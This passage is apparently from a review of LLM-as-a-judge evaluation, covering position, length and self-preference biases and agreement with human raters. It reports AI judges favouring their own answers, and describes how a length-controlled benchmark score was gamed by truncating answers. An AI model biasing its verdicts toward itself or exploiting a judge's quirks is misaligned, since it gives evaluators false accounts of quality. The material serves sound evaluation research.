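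Two other variants can be combined with any of these forms. A reasoning judge writes a long analysis before giving its verdict. With a panel, the evaluator uses several judges, usually from different companies, and averages their verdicts or takes a majority vote. Researchers have tested both mainly as remedies for self-preference.

### Order

To measure the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice. The two answers were so similar that people sometimes could not tell which was better. The table shows the results when the judges saw each pair in both orders. Some rows do not add up to 100% because some replies had format errors.

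| Judge | Same verdict after the swap | Chose the first answer both times | Chose the second answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Some inconsistency is excusable when the answers are equally good. A judge that chose at random would give the same verdict in both runs half the time. It would choose the answer shown first in both runs in 25% of cases, and the answer shown second in the other 25%. GPT-4 favoured the first position in both runs six times as often as the second, and Claude-v1 was far less consistent than random choice. When the researchers changed the assistants' names, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and its reversals mostly favoured the second answer, which suggests that it had partly been choosing the name "Assistant A".

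The prompt had told all three judges to ignore the order of the answers, so an instruction alone does not eliminate position bias. Adding three worked examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. With the same examples, GPT-3.5 switched from favoring the first answer to favoring the second.

The order in which the answers are presented matters most when they are hardest to tell apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the order was swapped in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% for coding to 42% for writing.

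Later judges have not all improved. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The swap reversed 55.4% of their verdicts overall and 78.8% of Gemma's. Random noise cannot produce such figures. If a judge chooses a particular answer with probability *p* in each run, whatever the order, the chance that two runs disagree is

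$$2p(1-p),$$

which is never more than 50%.

Judging each pair in both orders cancels position bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer gives each side one win. It also discards information. Suppose one model gives the better answer in 70% of comparisons, but order decides the verdict in 55% of them. Those become ties, and counting each as half a win gives the better model a win rate of 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 50% = 59%. The ranking is still right, but the lead shrinks by more than half, so the evaluator needs many more prompts to detect it.

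### Length

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information. They then put the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. In one judgment, GPT-3.5 cited as a strength the padded answer's "more comprehensive explanation", including "the rephrased definitions".

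GPT-4 failed in two of 23 cases, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 28%. Repeated text is also an unusually crude form of padding. A judge that can spot it may still give too much credit to an answer that spends 300 words on a point that needs 50.

Recent models still rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. After adjusting for which model wrote each answer, they found that doubling its length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Some of this preference may be justified, because the judges had to consider completeness and a longer medical answer often covers more. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

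A strict rubric may help. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no reward for length when judges marked answers against one.

#### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Instead of changing the judge, an evaluator can estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also judged the comparisons. Their formula extends the correction that Stiennon and colleagues had applied to human verdicts. It predicts the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to baseline *b* on prompt *x*:

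$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), turns any number *u* into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model term is the general difference in quality. In the length term, *L* is an answer's length and *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a much longer answer has only a limited effect beyond that of a slightly longer one. The constant φ measures how strongly length sways the judge for this pair of models. In the instruction term, γ describes how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ allows for models that do unusually well or badly on such prompts.

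The researchers fit these constants to the judge's existing verdicts, set the length term to zero and average the new predictions over all 805 prompts. Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we leave out the instruction term, the sum is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model had seemed better than the baseline only because it wrote more.

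They fit the difficulty of the prompts once, using all the models, and fit the other constants separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the older scores.

To test the correction, they asked models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers, before and after the correction.

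| Model | Concise answers | Normal answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

One added sentence in the prompt could put Claude 2.1 almost nine points above GPT-4's normal score. After the correction, the two were level. The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but Claude 2.1's scores still varied by 12 points, down from 15. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since asking a model to be concise can remove useful content.

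The corrected scores also ranked models more like Chatbot Arena did, with the rank correlation over 38 models rising from 0.94 to 0.98, although a difference this large could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Proprietary models, which tended to write less, generally moved up. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while the largest falls were among open models trained on preference data. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the developers of these open models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

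Setting the length term to zero assumes that the fair comparison is between answers of equal length. Like Arena's correction for style, this can remove deserved credit, for example when an answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning. The calculation also involves extrapolating a model's performance to lengths it seldom produces.

A developer can exploit that guess. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost and the answers of equal length won, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. The published version includes a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the score to 12.2%.

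### Preference for the judge's own answers

A model judge often has to grade its own answers, which no human rater had to do in the InstructGPT evaluation. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human raters gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues said they had too little data to tell whether self-preference caused the higher win rates. A controlled experiment would have been difficult because it required rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality.

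A judge's marks for its own answers can be misleading on their own, because the judge may give every model higher marks than other judges do. When Dubois and colleagues tried Mistral Large as the AlpacaEval judge, it gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7%. Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo did, 28.9% compared with 19.3%. Mistral Large, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus all ranked the five models tested in the same order.

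Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges prefer their own texts because they recognise them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each then picked the better of two summaries and, in a separate run, the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their recognition accuracy above 90%. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

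Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled the summaries with authors' names. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it, even if the label was false. False labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or when Llama 2 was the judge.

#### Separating merit from bias

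A strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used questions with known answers and looked at pairs in which only one answer was right. On a set of mathematics problems, the largest Qwen and Llama judges were right more than 95% of the time when they chose their own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it over a correct one 86% of the time on those problems and 73% of the time on factual questions.

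Even this is not clearly self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may simply be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took the questions that a judge had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how far its support fell:

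$$\Delta = P(\text{chooses its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{chooses another model's wrong answer}).$$

On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% when the alternative was correct. As a control, its wrong answers were replaced with another model's, and the average fell by only 19.3 points. Gemma 2 9B gave its own wrong answers an average of 33.9%, which was 5.9 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for about 90% of the judges' apparent bias toward their own answers.

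The remaining tenth still matters when two models are close, and the remainder was larger on some open-ended tasks. The control may also remove some real bias, because the judge may favour the replacement answer if it resembles the judge's own writing.

#### Recent models

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Ansari and colleagues tested newer ones with a different comparison. For each answer, they took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Because every judge ranked the same answer, a model that ranked its own answer highly did not count as biased if the other judges ranked it just as highly. The ranks below are derived from their published figures, with 1 as the best and 8 as the worst.

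| Model | Average rank from its own judge | Average rank from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but most of that was deserved, because the other judges also ranked its answers highest. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges ranked them in the middle.

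The judges saw the answers without the writers' names. When the researchers revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding names does little to prevent it. A more likely cause is that a model writes and judges by the same standard. If GPT-5.6 Sol favours heavily qualified medical answers, for example, it will both write them and rank them highly. That standard might even be better than the other judges', but finding out would require an outside check, such as the review by doctors that Ansari and colleagues had not completed.

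A model judge can seem harsh on its own answers when it marks them but favor them when it ranks them. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. An evaluator who checked only the marks would have concluded that Terra judged its own answers too harshly.

#### Relatives of the judge

Using a different model from the same company as the judge does not remove the bias. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, no judge saw its own answers, but each saw answers from its family. When the researchers compared different judges' support for the same family, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 percentage points, and the average over the four families was 6.7 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none,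 but this mostly measured quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

They also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. A language model assigns a probability to every token, and the typical probability was about twice as high for answers from the judge's own model family as for other answers. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Judges may therefore favour text that resembles what they would have written, though this is a correlation and leaves part of the effect unexplained.

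A model can also resemble its judge because of its training data. Many developers train small models on answers from large ones, and in *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the large model later acts as the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and used each set of answers to train a separate copy of Mistral-7B. The three large models then judged the trained copies.

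The score measures how far a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average from both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%. The score was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini but close to zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama, so the problem does not affect every pair. The score grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data.

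#### Rubrics, reasoning and panels as remedies

Rubrics reduce self-preference but do not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues turned the instructions in IFEval, which a program can check, into yes/no criteria for model judges. They then measured how often each judge passed an answer on a criterion it had failed, and divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. For example, the ratio is 1.5 if a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of those by unrelated models. Eleven of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a ratio of 1, which would mean no bias. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

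The bias was clearer when judges decided whether computer code would pass a test. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. The misunderstanding that led GPT-5 to write a bug could also stop it from seeing the bug, so favouritism may not be the reason. On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, GPT-5 overestimated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel. The open models showed significantly more self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they used rubrics or gave marks.

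*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no self-preference. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet's averages for the two differed by only 0.003. The paper used only one model from each family, so its evidence is much weaker than that of the larger studies, but it shows that a model judge does not always favor its own answers.

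The evidence on whether reasoning reduces judges' self-preference is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they wrote a long analysis first. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some judges but increased it in the Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval when judges put more effort into reasoning.

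Panels have a better record. In the IFEval test, a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as each member and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The quality of the judges contributed more to this improvement than their variety did. But Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that gave every family equal weight.

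An evaluator can also exclude any judge that shares a developer with the model it is grading. When *CoEval* (2026) applied this rule to a panel that was already diverse, no ranking changed and no model's score moved by more than 0.016. The rule can still miss a related judge, because a judge from another company may have supplied much of the model's training data, and most developers do not disclose what they trained on.

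## How closely model judges agree with people

Despite their biases, model judges often reach the same verdicts as people. Researchers usually justify using a judge by citing a single agreement rate. The best-known rate comes from the 2023 MT-Bench study, in which Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other.

### The 85% figure

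MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. For example, one task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction training. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. The table shows how often two verdicts matched on the same pair of answers to an initial question.

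| Who is compared | All votes | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| Two people | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The 85% covers only the votes in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner, which is 64% of the total. A GPT-4 verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie, so leaving out ties also removed these inconsistent verdicts. The published figures imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed on only about a third of the other 484 votes, in which at least one of them had a tie. Two people agreed on roughly 27% of such votes.

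Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. The researchers compared three judges with about 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | Agreement with visitors, all votes | Ties left out | Votes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

With ties included, GPT-4 is 11 points ahead of Claude-v1. Without ties, Claude-v1 looks almost as good, but more than half of the votes dropped out of its score because it often changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed.

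GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, possibly because two people can both make careless mistakes, while a steadier judge makes fewer. If one answer is always better and people make mistakes independently, 81% agreement between two people implies that each picks the better answer about 89% of the time. Even a judge that was always right would then agree with a person only about 89% of the time.

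GPT-4's lead over people is also uncertain. The four-point difference would have a standard error of about two points if all the votes were independent, but they aren't, because each person judged many answers to the same 80 questions. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, people agreed with each other 67% of the time and with GPT-4 66% of the time.

Agreement also depends on which models the judge compares. With ties excluded, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The 85% average includes some easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

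When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had probably missed something, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong. To tell these two effects apart, researchers would need to show people equally fluent arguments for the worse answer.

### Single verdicts and whole rankings

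An evaluator can correctly identify the better of two models even if some individual verdicts are wrong. Agreement between model judges and people can be measured on single comparisons (item-level) or on the ranking of whole models (system-level). AlpacaFarm shows how much the two can differ.

Dubois and colleagues built their judge from 13 simulated raters, which used different combinations of commercial models, prompts and worked examples. The simulated raters matched the majority verdict of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. Every rater had to pick a winner, so random guessing would have scored 50%. One GPT-4 prompt alone reached 68%, but the researchers kept the mixture because its verdicts varied more like those of a group of people.

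On single comparisons, then, the simulated raters were wrong about a third of the time by the crowdworkers' standard. Yet their ranking of ten systems was nearly the same as the human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical. Without tied ranks, the formula is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is how many places a system moves between the rankings. Two neighbouring pairs had changed places, so four systems moved by one place each. The sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/990, or 0.98.

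Random mistakes largely cancel out over many prompts, which is why the ranking could be so much better than the single verdicts. Suppose people prefer model A's answers on a share *w* of prompts, and a judge matches their verdict with probability *q*, whichever model they preferred. The judge then gives A a win rate of

$$w' = qw+(1-q)(1-w).$$

If *w* is 70% and *q* is 65%, A's win rate under the judge is 56%. This understates A's lead, but over 805 prompts it is still more than three standard errors above an even split.

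A judge's mistakes do not cancel out if they favour one model. If people prefer A on 45% of prompts, and a judge agrees with them on 85% of prompts but wrongly picks A on the other 15%, A's measured win rate is 60%. This judge agrees with people on individual prompts much more often than AlpacaFarm's does, but it still picks the wrong model overall.

AlpacaFarm's two ranking errors illustrate the difference.

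| System | Win rate from people | Win rate from simulated raters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Small model trained by reinforcement learning | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ChatGPT, with a length limit | 52.9% | 61.4% |

The first error could easily be chance, because each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The second is more serious, because people put the small model slightly ahead of ChatGPT, while the simulated raters put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead. Part of the discrepancy may come from training, since one copy of the small model was trained on human feedback and another on simulated feedback. But ChatGPT had only one version, and its win rate still differed by 8.5 points between human and simulated raters.

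The wide range of systems helps explain the high correlation, as it does in AlpacaFarm's comparison of public and real prompts. Among the six systems that the researchers had trained, the correlation was 0.94 and only one neighbouring pair was out of order, but a ranking of six systems is unlikely to reveal subtler errors. Human and simulated win rates can also differ when the rank correlation is high. They differed by 5 to 9 points even for the four systems that the researchers had not trained.

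### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In the largest recent comparison of judges, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks that define a correct verdict differently. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled with people's preferences, including ties. JudgeBench has 350 items in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The table shows Cohen's kappa for six of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

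| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B was almost level with Claude Opus 4.6, but on JudgeBench it was far behind. Checking the two judges only against MT-Bench would not have shown that Llama was much worse at recognising a correct answer.

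Not every change of rank matters, because all 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench and neighbouring ranks were less than 0.01 apart on average. Small errors could easily reorder them. Llama's fall of 15 places is too large to explain this way, because its kappa on JudgeBench was about 0.6 below the leader's. The researchers switched off reasoning, or kept it very short, for the models that can write it out before judging. Some of these models might do better with full reasoning, especially on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding problems.

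#### Judges that repeat the same bias

The researchers also ran most of the judges several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 (1 is perfect agreement), but it also had the strongest position bias. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. Qwen's share for the first position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away.

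A judge that favors an answer because of its position tends to repeat the same biased verdict when run again. Swapping the order of the answers reveals this bias, which can vary widely even among one company's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.2 points away from an even split.

Harder items also exposed weaknesses that MT-Bench had missed. Swapping the order of the answers made Llama 3.3 70B reverse 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench but 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 reversed 3.8% on MT-Bench and 2.2% on JudgeBench.

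Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict on MT-Bench (below 0.011 for every judge), but Ansari and colleagues found a strong effect of length in medical answers. The two studies used different tasks and formats, so the low correlation on MT-Bench is weak evidence that length can be ignored elsewhere.

#### Why 85% became 0.48

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but kappa was 34 to 41 points lower. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for. They argue that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

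The following calculation, which is not in the paper, does not support that explanation. It uses the paper's figures and those from the original MT-Bench study, and assumes that all the labels are equally common.

| Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, two labels (A or B) | 50% | 0.70 |
| 85%, three labels (A, B or tie) | 33% | 0.78 |
| 66%, three labels, ties included | 33% | 0.49 |

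Correcting 85% agreement for chance gives 0.70 or 0.78, not 0.48. A value of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%, which would happen only if one label covered more than four-fifths of the comparisons. But Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

The treatment of ties is a better explanation. The paper's agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called ties. Its kappa appears to include them, because it compares each judge with the human labels, which the paper lists as A, B and tie. If so, the two numbers are based on different sets of comparisons. GPT-4's agreement in 2023 was 66% with ties included, which gives a kappa of 0.49, very close to the figure in question.

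RewardBench is a useful check because its labels include no ties. With two equally common labels, correcting for chance should lower the score by the disagreement rate. The judges averaged 91% agreement, so the expected drop is about 9 points, and the observed drop was about 10. On MT-Bench, the expected drop is 17 points with two labels or 8 with three, but the observed drop averaged 39.

Two people agreed on 63% of first-turn comparisons on MT-Bench with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. On follow-up questions they agreed 67% of the time, a kappa of about 0.50. A kappa of 0.48 is therefore roughly what two people would achieve, as is the judges' full range of 0.38 to 0.51. Much of the disagreement comes from comparisons on which people are also divided, which helps explain why MT-Bench hardly separates good judges from mediocre ones.

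Norman and colleagues are right that an agreement rate needs a correction for chance. The evaluator also needs to report how many ties they left out.

### Agreement depends on the question

How closely model judges agree with people depends on the kind of judging. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 language tasks. According to Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, that study found that agreement varied widely across datasets, judges, the qualities assessed and the kinds of people who supplied the ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human ratings for the particular task before using it.

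Later studies suggest that narrow questions are easier to agree on. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had OLMo2-32B mark short texts from 0 to 2 and marked about 1,200 of the texts themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used a yes/no question about whether an answer broke a particular rule. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared marks for the accuracy of answers and counted a judge as human-like if its average kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average.

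| Study and question | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Macocco and colleagues: is the required topic present? | 0.78 | 0.82 (average over questions) |
| Macocco and colleagues: is the text fluent? | 0.62 | 0.82 (average over questions) |
| Macocco and colleagues: does it follow the instruction? | 0.46 | 0.82 (average over questions) |
| *EUDAIMONIA*: does it break the rule? | 0.71 | within 0.05 of the judge's figure |
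| *Judge's Verdict*: how accurate is it? | 0.78–0.82 (human-like judges) | 0.80 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because Macocco and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Some samples were also small, with 90 answers in *EUDAIMONIA* and 30 texts for the human figure from Macocco and colleagues.

The low agreement score for instruction following was largely due to 176 cases, nearly half of all disagreements on that question, in which the judge gave full marks and a person gave only 1. In a typical case, the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the model defined the word "belief". The judge accepted this as a relevant answer, but the researchers thought it followed the instruction poorly. Macocco and colleagues say that without this mismatch, agreement would be close to that for the other questions.

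More raters or texts would not have solved this problem, because the judge and the researchers applied different standards. Adding an example to the judge's prompt might have solved it. The judge's standard is also plausible, and the person who wrote the instruction is best placed to decide between the two.

### Judges that agree with each other

Model judges from different companies may share a standard that people do not, so their agreement with each other does not confirm a verdict. In Chatbot Arena data from 2023, with ties left out, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with each other 94% to 96% of the time, but with visitors 83% to 87% of the time.

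*M-GATE* (2026), which tests grammar and translation in many languages, compared three model judges with three people on 300 items. The average correlation was 0.83 between two judges, 0.71 between two people and about 0.65 between a judge and a person. However, the judges' average marks correlated with the people's average marks at 0.78.

Averaging raises the correlation because it removes some of each rater's individual errors. If all the marks vary by similar amounts, the expected correlation between two three-member averages is

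$$r_{\text{averages}}=\frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+2r_{JJ}}{3}\cdot\dfrac{1+2r_{HH}}{3}}},$$

where *r_JH* is the correlation between one judge and one person, *r_JJ* between two judges and *r_HH* between two people. The *M-GATE* figures give 0.77, almost exactly the observed value. With unlimited numbers of similar judges and people, the correlation would rise to 0.65/√(0.83 × 0.71), or about 0.85. The remaining distance from 1 is an estimate of how far the shared standard of the judges differs from that of the people, and a bigger panel cannot remove it.

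In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in a small study of legal reasoning. GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three law students and three model judges marked how thorough each step of the reasoning was. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.41 among the model judges and 0.09 among the students. The model judges' marks correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33.

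Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The students' marks are a weak basis for that conclusion. Nearly all of them were 4 or 5, which left little variation for measuring agreement, although the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. If an alpha of 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's marks, the average of three students' marks has a reliability of 3 × 0.09/(1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks considerably better compared with that limit than with 1.

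Agreement at the system level was also much better than the correlations suggest, with all the students and judges ranking the three prompts in the same order. The judges could therefore have helped a developer choose a prompt, but their marks would have been a poor guide to whether a particular assessment was thorough.

Model judges do not always agree closely with each other, though. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict on repeated runs 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. The choice of judge can matter more than random variation in its output, and rerunning one judge many times will not reveal that source of error.

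#### Different difficult cases

Model judges and people can also agree on which texts are good but find different texts hard to judge. Cong and colleagues looked for this in SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had marked each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers had 17 small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, give the same kinds of marks.

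A statistical model from educational testing then predicted each mark from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and the criterion. A case counted as difficult if its actual marks were far from the predictions. The model judges' estimates of quality correlated with people's at 0.37, but the correlation for difficulty was only 0.15 (0.09 when calculated from ranks).

| Criterion | Difficult for people | Difficult for judges |
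|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Checking a summary for consistency means comparing its claims with the article, which may be especially hard for small models. Coherence depends more on a reader's overall impression, and people may judge it by more varied standards.

The two groups may have more in common than the low correlation for difficulty suggests. The measure is what remains after the main patterns have been removed, so it contains a lot of noise, which lowers correlations. The opposite results for consistency and coherence are better evidence of a real difference, and they persisted when the researchers changed how they calculated difficulty.

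### Whether human agreement is the right ceiling

A judge's agreement with people is usually easier to interpret next to the agreement between people, but the comparison can be unfair. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies compare the judge with the median of several people's marks, but compare people with each other individually. A median is steadier than one person's mark, so it is easier to agree with.

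The fairer method holds out one person at a time and compares their marks with the median of the others. A study by He and colleagues applied it to three sets of software engineering ratings, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. The best judges from the original studies all scored below the held-out people overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges, which included the older GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo.

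Work by He and colleagues shows that model judges can seem to beat people on the items people disagree about most because of how those items are chosen. If researchers select items because three people gave them very different marks, those three people must look inconsistent on them, but a judge whose marks weren't used in the selection may not. He and colleagues tested this by putting a held-out person in the judge's place. On contested code summaries, that person seemed to have the same kind of advantage over the others as GPT-4-turbo did.

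The MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm comparisons mostly avoid this problem. MT-Bench compared both the judge and a person with individual human verdicts, and AlpacaFarm compared both the judge and a held-out person with the majority verdict of three people. Their finding that judges agree with people about as often as another person does is therefore sound for those raters and prompts, though other raters might have given a different result.

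#### Experts and crowdworkers

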